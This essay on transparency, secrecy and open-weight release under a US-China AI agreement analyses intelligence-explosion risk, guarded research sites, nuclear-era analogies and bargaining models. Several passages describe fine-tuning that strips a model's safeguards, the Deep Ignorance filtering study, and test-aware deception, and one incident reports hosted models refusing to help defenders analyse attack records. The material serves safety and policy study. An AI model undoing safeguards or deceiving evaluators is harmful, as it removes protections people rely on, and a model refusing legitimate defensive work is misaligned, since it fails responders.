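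Some methods are also harder to copy than others. A competent team could use a new architecture after reading a good description of it. The team would gain less from reading about a huge library of practice tasks, software built around particular chips, or a technique that works only in very large training runs. The governments would steer companies towards these harder-to-copy improvements.

Companies could still research new algorithms, but they would have to publish them. The difficulty is that the governments would then have to decide in time which were too dangerous to use. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, which would let a model pick up new abilities while it works. Safety cases then rely on studying a model before release, so a model that kept learning afterwards would undermine them. Outsiders quickly notice the work and argue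 about it in public. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other before they agree to ban it.

In this example, publication works as intended, because outsiders see the danger early. But a covert project could read the same results and would still have them after the ban. The governments could reveal less by banning a line of research before it produced results, though they would then know less about whether the ban was necessary.

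1a3orn welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI but objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes over methods. Governments would want to know the rules before signing a deal that let each cripple the other's economy. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to propose, and that handling disputes case by case with full transparency would still be much better than the status quo. That may be so, but long negotiations do more harm when the disputed method is already public.

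The most dangerous discovery might come from a small group rather than a large research site. If such a group published the kind of highly efficient method that the critic of *AI 2040* feared, a covert project would no longer need many chips, and the plan's main protection would fail.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replied that sudden gains from new architectures seem to be rare at compute levels far below the frontier. The commenter would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort to find them.

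The history of the transformer partly supports this reply. Its 7.2-fold saving in compute was large, but not nearly enough to let a few machines replace a data centre. The feared method would have to take few resources to find and also work very well on little hardware.

However, Plan A might well increase research effort. It would give many more people access to the newest models, the training code and the results of experiments, and AI systems could help them search. Someone looking for a safer design could find a more efficient one by accident. Even a rare discovery becomes more likely over a decade, and the plan has no remedy once the discovery is published.

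### If the agreement collapses

Relying on chips for progress creates its own danger. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson compares the plan to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so fast that people may lose control. The plan would prevent one by holding back methods from about 2030, but chips would keep accumulating.

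Davidson calculates that the world's AI compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, after two tenfold increases, an explosion would therefore run about 25 times faster than it would have without the extra chips. In 2040, after four tenfold increases, it would run about 600 times faster. An explosion that might have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

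Publishing methods would add to this danger. Every company and government could read about techniques the governments had banned as too dangerous. A party that broke the agreement could start using them all at once, on far more chips than it had when the agreement began.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* disputes the speeds, because extra compute doesn't shorten every step. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, researchers must wait a week however many chips they own. This is a good reason to doubt the 600-fold figure in particular. But even a much smaller increase in speed could leave governments very little time to respond.

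*AI 2040* estimates a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

They answer that the parties would destroy the new chips if the deal broke down. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, where the United States could do the same. Each side's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other.

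Davidson doubts that a government could detect cheating and respond within days, and he is even less sure that it would choose to. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. The plan would also put chip factories and robots at risk, so by the mid-2030s retaliation could destroy most of both countries' physical economies.

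Even successful retaliation would destroy chips but leave the published methods intact. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent. If the parties destroyed everything except the chips they had put in storage, the American share would rise to 80 percent and the Chinese share would fall to 8 percent. But China would still know every method that American companies had published. Davidson fears that China might then win a renewed race and that this could end in a global dictatorship. He is broadly sympathetic to the plan and doesn't consider this objection decisive.

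He leans towards starting with the opposite arrangement, in which the parties stop adding chips and let methods improve slowly. They could add chips later, whereas governments would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had built. He acknowledges that large models reasoning in readable text are probably safer than small ones using neuralese. New methods would also probably leak to covert projects. To limit the damage, he suggests better security, methods that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on a covert project's chips.

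Total research transparency would be a poor fit for Davidson's arrangement, because if AI improved mainly through new methods, publishing them would give a covert project most of the progress made under the agreement. Under Plan A, most of the progress would come from chips that a covert project doesn't have, so the parties could publish their methods with less risk.

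## The case for sharing with treaty partners and allies but not the public

The parties to an agreement could share their AI methods and model weights with one another but withhold them from everyone else. American and Chinese officials would both know how the leading companies trained their models, so each government could check that the other was keeping to the agreement's limits.

Sharing methods only with treaty partners and allies would leave fewer people able to exploit a dangerous discovery, but it would exclude the outside critics who make total research transparency attractive to the AI Futures Project. A covert project run by one of the parties would be harder to guard against, because that party's government would have access to the methods. The AI Futures Project describes two versions of this position, and only the stricter one tries to keep methods from governments.

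### Guarded research sites

Under the looser version, filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a security boundary with their chips and a team of American and Chinese auditors. Any information could enter. The weights of finished models could be sent to the serving sites, the auditors could send out reports once both governments had approved them, and the researchers could go home.

Suppose a company on the site trains a model with a new architecture. The auditors could read the code, question the staff and decide whether the model was safe to release. They would write a report on the model's capabilities and the architecture's risks. Depending on how much the governments removed from the report, outsiders might learn almost as much as if the company had published everything, or little more than whether the auditors were satisfied.

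The AI Futures Project expects methods to leak mainly through people who come and go, because they remember what they worked on.

Under the stricter version, algorithmic security, the researchers and auditors therefore stay inside and cannot communicate with anyone outside. Weights could still go to the serving sites, but detailed reports could not leave, partly because someone might hide pieces of the weights in their wording.

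The AI Futures Project guesses that about 14 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under algorithmic security, compared with 47 percent under filtered transparency. It says it has no expertise in security, but if the figures are roughly right, algorithmic security would cut the leakage by more than two-thirds.

Even then, sharing the weights would reveal some information. Engineers need to know a model's architecture to run it, so staff at the serving sites would learn the architecture, but not how the company had trained the model. The sites would also need guards.

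Under the stricter version, an auditor who thinks a company's safety case is weak can tell her government that she objects, but she can't explain why without describing the method. Her government can't ask an outside expert whether she is right. The AI Futures Project describes this as "handing off trust" to the auditors. Each government would also have to worry that its auditors had grown too friendly with the company's staff, or that the other side had bribed or threatened them.

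The researchers would have to stay for as long as their methods were worth hiding, which could be years. Many good researchers would probably refuse, and some might join a covert project that let them see their families.

### Trust between the parties

Countries can keep methods from the public without weakening inspection, because auditors can still read the unpublished code. Withholding methods from the other party is much more likely to cause trouble. If the United States let Chinese inspectors count its chips but not look at any training code, the inspectors couldn't rule out that it was hiding a method that would make a small undeclared cluster dangerous. They would have good reason to suspect that it was preparing to cheat, even if it only wanted to protect its companies' commercial secrets.

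Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They also accept that thorough verification may leak sensitive information. Astral Codex Ten describes the aim of Plan A as a deal that benefits each side even if it expects the other to cheat whenever it can. Neither government could be confident that it would benefit from such a deal if it couldn't see what the other's researchers were doing.

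Secrecy can also lead a government to overestimate its rival. According to a 2024 version of a paper by Trager and his co-authors, a state that makes this mistake may overinvest in capability, which raises the risk of disaster. A government that can't see its partner's methods might start a covert project as insurance.

Letting each side see the other's capabilities would correct mistaken estimates of them, but it would not always calm the two sides down. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. A state that learns it is far behind may give up the race, while one that learns it is close has more reason to hurry. Under an agreement, though, inspectors might notice if a government started to hurry.

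The critic of *AI 2040* who wanted security clearances for AI researchers conceded that other countries would invest more in their own research if Washington kept its knowledge from them, and that avoiding this was "worth a lot". The critic therefore wanted the two countries to have people in each other's laboratories.

### If both governments have the same method

One objection was that this arrangement could be unstable, because if researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, each government could run it without the other knowing. The person who raised this, probably Lukas Finnveden (another participant praised his comments in the discussion by name), noted that governments can probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than anyone else can.

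He saw two possible answers. Both governments might fear losing control of such a system so much that each would refuse to run it, even knowing that the other could. He thought this possible, but refusing would take much more conviction than signing the agreement. Alternatively, the critic might accept that the agreement would fail at that point, but still value secrecy because it gave safety research more time or kept the method from lone individuals until then.

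The critic chose something close to the second answer, and estimated a 95 percent chance of human extinction within three years even if only the two governments had the method. On that view, keeping the method from the public only delays extinction.

Other participants doubted that anyone would find such a method. One estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, most of what the parties shared would be of limited use to a project with few chips. But the objection concerns the other 10 percent, where one exceptional discovery could be enough.

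Publishing a method would give it to both governments, just as sharing it between them would. If each government instead kept its discoveries to itself, one would have the method alone and the other wouldn't know there was anything to look for. Sharing between the parties at least gives both the same warning, and they could respond with more inspections or a lower cap on chips.

Algorithmic security comes closest to an answer. If the researchers and auditors stayed inside the site, neither government would have the method, so neither could use it in a covert project. The protection would last only as long as the host government left the site alone. Tom Davidson warns in his Forethought article that a state breaking the agreement could copy the weights and algorithmic insights just before the other side destroyed its data centres, and so have a head start when both began to rebuild.

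### Which allies would be insiders

The methods become harder to keep secret as more governments see them. Scher and colleagues would begin with an Executive Council of the United States and China and might later add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have a strong claim to join, since the world's most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. If all NATO members signed along with China, as Finke assumes, more than thirty governments would have the methods, which probably wouldn't stay secret for long.

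The parties could let an ally join without showing it everything. The ally might accept the compute limits and receive the auditors' reports, while only American and Chinese auditors entered the research sites. Most allies would see that as a poor substitute for full membership.

Citizens of countries outside the boundary could still use the best models, because the serving sites would accept requests from anyone. Those countries' companies would lose more. A South Korean developer that trained its own models would fall behind competitors inside the boundary and couldn't catch up by reading their papers. It also couldn't hire staff from the guarded sites if they couldn't leave.

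Without access to the methods and weights, allied governments would have to trust other countries' auditors. If Canada bought an American model to help run its civil service, it couldn't check for itself whether the company had trained the model to favour a political party or the American government. The AI Futures Project worries that even auditors with access might miss this. American auditors might be too busy to notice a bias, or might share it, and Chinese auditors might not care.

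Some excluded states would consider building their own programs. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. Finke argues that the parties might have legal grounds to leave the agreement if an outside state gained a realistic chance of overtaking them. One determined outsider could therefore bring the agreement down. Finke recommends a notice period of only four months for leaving, because that is the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far.

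A state outside the agreement would still need chips. The coalition could refuse to sell them, and Scher and colleagues suggest sanctions for states that persist. These measures would work better against a state with no chip industry than against one whose factories the coalition depends on.

### Britain and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The United States excluded Britain, a close ally, from shared nuclear research at the start of the nuclear age. British scientists had helped to develop the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which pooled the two countries' efforts. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Act's secrecy rules covered civilian as well as military information, and offenders could face the death penalty, according to Brown's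 *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

The Act took effect on 1 January 1947 and cut off Canada as well as Britain, according to the UK Defence Journal. A week later, a small group of British ministers met in secret and decided to build a bomb. Britain tested a bomb of about 25 kilotons off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*.

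British leaders had wanted their own bomb for years before the Act, which suggests that the Act did not cause the British program. Brown describes Britain as the first state to decide to acquire a bomb, in September 1941. That summer, Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, argued against leaving the work to the Americans because, however much he trusted them, he did not want to put himself "completely at [their] mercy". British officials began contingency plans for producing plutonium in September 1945, eleven months before Truman signed the Act. That November, Churchill told Parliament that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him.

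The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022) reports that in January 1947, before NATO existed, ministers wanted to deter the Soviet Union and also cared about prestige and independence. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, said that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". The historian Margaret Gowing concluded that Britain had to make its own bomb if it wanted to be sure of an atomic deterrent. In her account, the lack of guaranteed protection seems to matter more than the lack of information.

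Canada had also taken part in the wartime project and lost access under the same Act, but it never built a bomb. Exclusion alone was evidently not enough to make a capable ally start a weapons program.

The Act probably did affect the kind of program Britain had, since without it the two countries might have worked together or divided the work. An arrangement in 1948 restored some technical exchange, and after the first Soviet test in 1949 Britain pressed for full collaboration, including on weapons. Then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British program who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, which ended any chance of a joint program. It is hard to know whether a generous offer in 1946 would have persuaded Britain to do without its own bomb, but Cherwell's and Bevin's remarks suggest that it would not.

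The cut-off also came too late to keep Britain from learning the basics, because its scientists went home with what they had learned in the Manhattan Project. Despite American secrecy, the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years before Britain did, with help from Fuchs.

The United States restored cooperation with Britain in 1958. Brown gives much of the credit to Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's diplomacy and to American alarm over Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. By then Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, so the United States had less to withhold. Britain regained access despite building its own weapons, and building them may have helped. An ally left out of an AI agreement could reasonably conclude that starting its own program was the best way to be let in.

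### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and Article IV committed all parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union at first agreed only to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to other states. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to protect access to civilian technology. They had reason to make concessions, because American intelligence had judged that several of the objecting countries could build a bomb within a decade.

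Stafford and Trager estimate that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. They accept that alliances also helped limit the number, since some states could rely on a partner's weapons. Dane Swango, whom they cite, rejects the idea that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that signed and was willing to help some that didn't. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, however, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements.

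Several studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though one also found that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate over whether the whole system has done more harm than good.

Stafford and Trager examine when such a bargain could work for AI by modeling a race between two states, one of which starts ahead. In each round, each state decides whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Each discovery brings immediate benefits, which are larger for a state if the other doesn't have the discovery. Any discovery might also produce "transformative AI", and nobody knows in advance which one will. The first state to develop it gains in every later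 round, while the other loses.

Under the bargain, the state that is behind stops its research. Each time the leading state makes a new discovery, it shares an older one with the other state, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

The leader could instead pay the other state to stop racing, but this can fail where sharing would work. The state that stopped would fall further behind with every discovery until it could no longer race effectively, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. Expecting this, the other state would refuse the money at the start. Sharing avoids the problem because it keeps the weaker state close enough to threaten a return to the race. In some other cases, only payments work.

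Whether a lead prevents a race depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they bring small benefits, a large enough lead prevents a race, because the weaker state accepts a deal or gives up. If they bring moderate benefits and the final prize is very large, the lead may have to be neither too small nor too large to prevent one. In one example, a state one discovery behind prefers to race, a leader three or more ahead prefers not to share, and both accept a deal to share only when the lead is two discoveries. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no lead prevents a race.

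Stafford and Trager also consider a weaker state that can do research in secret. Such a state is much like a covert project, because it can keep receiving the leader's discoveries while it works on its own. In some cases it gains so much from this that the leader won't agree to share at all. In others the bargain survives even though the leader can't monitor the weaker state. This can happen, for instance, when transformative AI is probably a long way off or accidents would be very harmful, because secret research then isn't worth the expense and risk.

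The paper is a preliminary draft and does not claim to reach firm policy conclusions. Nobody can measure the lead of American companies over Chinese ones in the model's units, so we can't use Finke's figure of about seven months to judge whether the gap is right for a deal. Ordinary advances in AI are already worth a lot of money, which makes any bargain harder in the model.

The model does not fit the United States and China well. In it, the leading state continues its work and eventually builds transformative AI while the other state stands aside. China would be unlikely to accept that role, and an agreement to limit frontier AI would restrain both countries.

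The bargain makes more sense between the coalition and the states outside it. The coalition could offer methods that were, say, a year old to any country that accepted inspections and gave up frontier development. Keeping the delay fixed would matter because sharing that closed the gap could bring about the danger the coalition wanted to avoid. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that under some conditions a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

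Methods also differ from nuclear fuel and equipment, which suppliers can stop delivering. If a country broke its promise, the coalition could withhold future methods but not take back those it had already shared. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could let others use its technology without explaining how it works. Scher and colleagues would offer member states security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The coalition could cut off that access quickly, and a covert project would learn much less from it than from a description of the methods.

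## The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that withholding hurts legitimate users more than states that break the agreement. Such a state may be able to steal a model, copy part of one by distillation or train its own, but a university laboratory, a hospital's security team or a small country usually can't. If the parties stopped releasing models, these users could lose access altogether, while a covert project might only be delayed.

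The argument is strongest for weights, because hardly anyone outside the largest companies could afford to train a frontier model from a published description.

### Research that needs the weights

Safety researchers often want to do more than query a model hosted by a company. They may want to record the model's internal values as it runs, change some of them, or train it further to see whether its safeguards survive. They also need the same version to stay available so that others can repeat the experiment.

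Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on material of their choice. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo the safeguards that developers add to a finished model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model is harder to corrupt if its original training data excludes dangerous material.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). One model was trained on all the data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. A less strict filter used a small AI classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering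 took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge but much worse on the biology the team wanted to remove. The team then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology text, which took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid a rival safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's handling of dangerous subjects. The same text did not change what the filtered models knew about the removed biology.

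Filtering failed when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because the models could read it there. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The models were small, and the test used multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. It did not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

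The team needed a published architecture, a public dataset and the freedom to alter its models in ways meant to break them, so it could not have done this through a hosted service. It also used an open-weight model from Meta to draw up the list of terms, and released its own models so that others could build on the work.

An agreement could obstruct such research without mentioning it. Each of these models took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The MIRI draft would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations. A ban on releasing frontier weights, however, would not have affected the study, because its models were far from the frontier.

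Data filtering could make open release safer, but it would do little to hold back a covert project, because a state could supply the missing documents itself. The other parties would also worry about the model's skill at AI research, which a developer could hardly filter out without making the model bad at programming.

Some hosted services allow fine-tuning, and researchers have used it to find flaws in closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to compromise the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. The attack also worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model. Outsiders can therefore find serious flaws in a closed model if the company gives them the right tools, but the company can withdraw those tools.

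### Older models and supervised access

People who favour withholding can reply that researchers would still have older models. Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded, and O'Brien and colleagues got their result with a 2023 architecture. If an agreement held AI at roughly its current level, an old open model would stay fairly close to the best ones for years.

But some questions are about a particular new model. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, asked whether this was because the model recognised the tests. Researchers can't answer that by studying an older model.

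The supply of older models also depends on companies choosing to release them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the leading laboratories don't release even their old models, partly because they fear distillation. It proposes an antitrust exemption that would let laboratories cooperate on security, in return for releasing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

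Supervised access could fill part of the gap. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, outsiders can only question the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds some fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internal numbers. White-box access lets them examine and change the model's internal workings and decide how further training should alter it. A company can offer some of these deeper tools through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, so many experiments could in principle be run without downloading them.

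In practice, outsiders have had much less access. Most evaluators get only black-box access, which has proved unreliable for finding hidden flaws. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues note that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

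Deeper access also brings back some of the risk that withholding is meant to remove. An evaluator may be able to work out details of a model's architecture from its scores for each possible next word. Someone with white-box access might even reconstruct some of the weights. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that keep data secret during a computation, could reduce this risk. But they need all parties online at the same time, and most run on ordinary processors. Graphics chips ran models about 12 times as fast in tests cited by Gomes.

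Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. That may be right, but they only reviewed existing practice and did not test whether researchers with supervised access find as much as researchers who have the weights.

They also focus on evaluators who check a model for known dangers, usually at the company's invitation, but much safety research starts with an idea nobody has asked for. An agreement could give outsiders a right to experiment. The AI Futures Project's plan would do this by selling them computing time at research sites. Nobody has built such a site, and METR's trouble with limited questions and redactions suggests companies would not offer this much access voluntarily.

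### Defenders without a model of their own

People who defend computer systems may need model weights at short notice. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives an example from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The response team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers with leading commercial models, but these refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job by running GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies.

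The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can hinder a defender during an emergency, but not how often this happens or how quickly a company would have lifted the restriction if the team had asked. Commey also notes that a defender could keep a vetted private model for emergencies, or companies could give identified responders special access. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a self-hosted model in reserve.

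### Commey's model of who has to wait

Commey uses a mathematical model to compare how long withholding delays different groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can try to get a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or using a foreign release. Defenders can also try to get one, but often have fewer ways to do so. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to obtain.

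In Commey's main example, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not base them on measurements.

The gain from release depends on the chance that a group would otherwise still be waiting for a substitute. Suppose a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and a period of t years is divided into n short steps. The chance of finding a substitute in each step is about λt/n, so the chance of still having none after t years is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the steps get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt).

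Now let q be the capability that the model would give the group. If the developer withholds the model, the group's expected capability after t years is q × (1 − e^(−λt)). If the developer releases it, the group has the full q. Release therefore adds q × e^(−λt), which gives these results if the model is equally useful to everyone:

| Group | Rate per year | Added by release, at one year | Added by release, at two years |
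|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.39q | 0.15q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50q | 0.25q |
| Opportunistic attackers | near 0 | nearly q | nearly q |

Open release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries because defenders are more likely to lack a substitute without it. Opportunistic attackers gain the most because they would almost never find a substitute on their own.

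The advantage for defenders depends on the assumption of equal usefulness. In his fuller calculations, Commey sets q at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release adds more to the adversaries' capability than to the defenders' for roughly the first seven months, and more to the defenders' after that.

Commey also gives a reason why adversaries might find substitutes faster. Each group chooses how much effort to spend on the search. More effort raises its rate, but the cost grows with the square of the effort, so each additional unit costs more than the last. Future access also counts for less than access now. A group keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as the earlier access is worth. In symbols, its best effort e satisfies

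c × e = v × k / (λ₀ + k × e + ρ)²

where c sets the cost of effort, v is the value of access, k is how much each unit of effort raises the rate, λ₀ is the rate without any effort, and ρ is the rate at which the group discounts the future. The left side rises with effort and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution. A group searches faster if it values the model more, is better at searching or can search more cheaply. A well-funded spy agency may have all three advantages over a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software.

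The equation doesn't show that stricter secrecy provokes more theft, because the groups in the model don't respond to how strict the restrictions are. Commey leaves that for later work.

### Why faster substitutes don't settle the matter

Release is not necessarily the better policy just because adversaries find substitutes faster. The extra capability may help attackers do more harm than it helps defenders do good, and a developer can't undo a release. Commey therefore compares the total benefits and harms of four policies: keeping control of the model, giving it to selected defenders before releasing it, releasing it at once with safeguards, and releasing it with minimal restrictions.

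Under his main assumptions, giving defenders a head start of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067. Immediate release with safeguards is close behind at −1.112, followed by controlled access at −1.459 and release with minimal restrictions at −1.955. In the model, selected defenders have about a 72 percent chance of deploying their protection within that window and before an adversary finds a substitute.

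Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards came first in 43.6 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access came first in 32.3 percent of cases when he widened the range of assumptions and in 7.7 percent when he narrowed it.

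Even when anyone can download a model for free, attackers may be able to use it before defenders can. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its largest open model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A state could probably get that many, but a small hospital couldn't. When Commey accounts for such delays, releasing a model immediately with safeguards is better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders can put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries can.

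### When the adversary is a state breaking the agreement

A covert state project has good reason to search hard for a substitute for a withheld model, so it may well find one faster than Commey's typical adversary. If it already has one that is good enough, withholding the model doesn't hinder the project and only deprives defenders. This is the best argument for open release when the adversary is a treaty violator. But a model good enough to find software flaws may not be good enough to speed up AI research, in which case the project would still want a better one.

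Even a short delay could matter, because inspectors would be looking for the project during it. Suppose they had a steady chance of finding the project, with an average search time of two years, while the project searched for a substitute at Commey's rate of 0.95. The inspectors would find the project before it found a substitute about one time in three. If the parties had released the model, the project would have had it from the start. The two-year figure is invented, but any reasonable chance of detection gives a delay some value.

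Defenders may also be unable to offset the harm. In Commey's model, better defence reduces the damage an attacker can do. That makes sense for cybersecurity, where a hospital can patch its software before an attack, but no patch would protect the hospital from a covert project that loses control of a superintelligent system. If defensive use doesn't reduce the harm, the defenders' larger gain no longer counts in favour of release. The case for release then rests on the ordinary benefits of open models and whatever they contribute to safety research.

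That contribution could still be large, because outside researchers might find a way to make advanced AI controllable. The method would help even if a covert project succeeded, provided the project used it. Commey's figures for defenders don't measure this kind of contribution.

### *The Open-Weight Paradox*

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights could drive AI use out of sight. Most countries can't train a frontier model. He cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, 30 of them with the graphics chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15 percent.

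Countries without this equipment can download a model, adapt it to their own languages and laws, and run a smaller version on ordinary servers. Gomes expects that without this option, some users would come to depend on foreign companies, and others would turn to unapproved tools or to providers with weaker oversight. Governments would then know less about how people were using AI and would not necessarily be any safer.

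His evidence for this shift is indirect. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, but chips are much harder to copy than weights. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That is evidence of people breaking workplace rules, but it is little evidence of what they would do if developers stopped releasing new models. Neither example compares a place that restricted open weights with a similar place that didn't.

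Gomes also writes mainly about restrictions that one country imposes alone. If the United States stopped its companies from releasing weights, users could switch to Chinese models. An agreement that bound both countries would avoid much of this problem, because it would cover most of the developers users could switch to. Other countries would still depend on American and Chinese services.

Gomes would instead put controls in the chips. A secure component would record large training runs and report regularly to an oversight body, and the chip would lose some of its abilities if the reports stopped. Most existing chips have no such controls, and Gomes accepts that they would stay in use for years. He compares this to the phase-out of leaded gasoline, in which governments could tolerate old supplies while new ones improved. The comparison is weak for a covert project, which could do its damage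 with the old chips.

The proposal is also less open than the title suggests. Gomes would tie the most capable models to approved machines to prevent unauthorised copying, so users would not have open weights in the usual sense. For the most dangerous systems, his position is fairly close to that of people who want to guard weights. He concedes that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and says he objects only to restrictions without a supervised alternative.

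### Who favours open weights

The open letter that American technology companies published in July 2026 made a broader case than the warning about Chinese competition. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the letter argued that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let more people look for flaws. The signatories admitted that developers lose control of a model once they release it, but argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

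Many of the companies that signed the open-weights letter would profit from open release. Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models, Dell sells servers, and Hugging Face hosts the files. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the original list of signatories. OpenAI signed soon afterwards, though it keeps its strongest models closed. Because of these interests, the companies' support is weak evidence that open release is safe, though their arguments may still be right.

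Smaller companies have a more direct interest. According to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, more than 200 startups wrote to the US government that week to oppose a ban on foreign models, which they feared would leave them dependent on a few large American suppliers.

Anthropic has been the most prominent critic of open release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that powerful open models are harder to control because developers can't revoke or update them, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic sells closed models, so it also has a commercial interest.

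The US government has mostly supported American open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed them, and in August 2026 the White House left them out of a voluntary testing scheme for advanced models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), people familiar with the plan said that open models might later need review if their capabilities jumped. A model could therefore go untested before release because it was open, even though its developer could not withdraw it afterwards.

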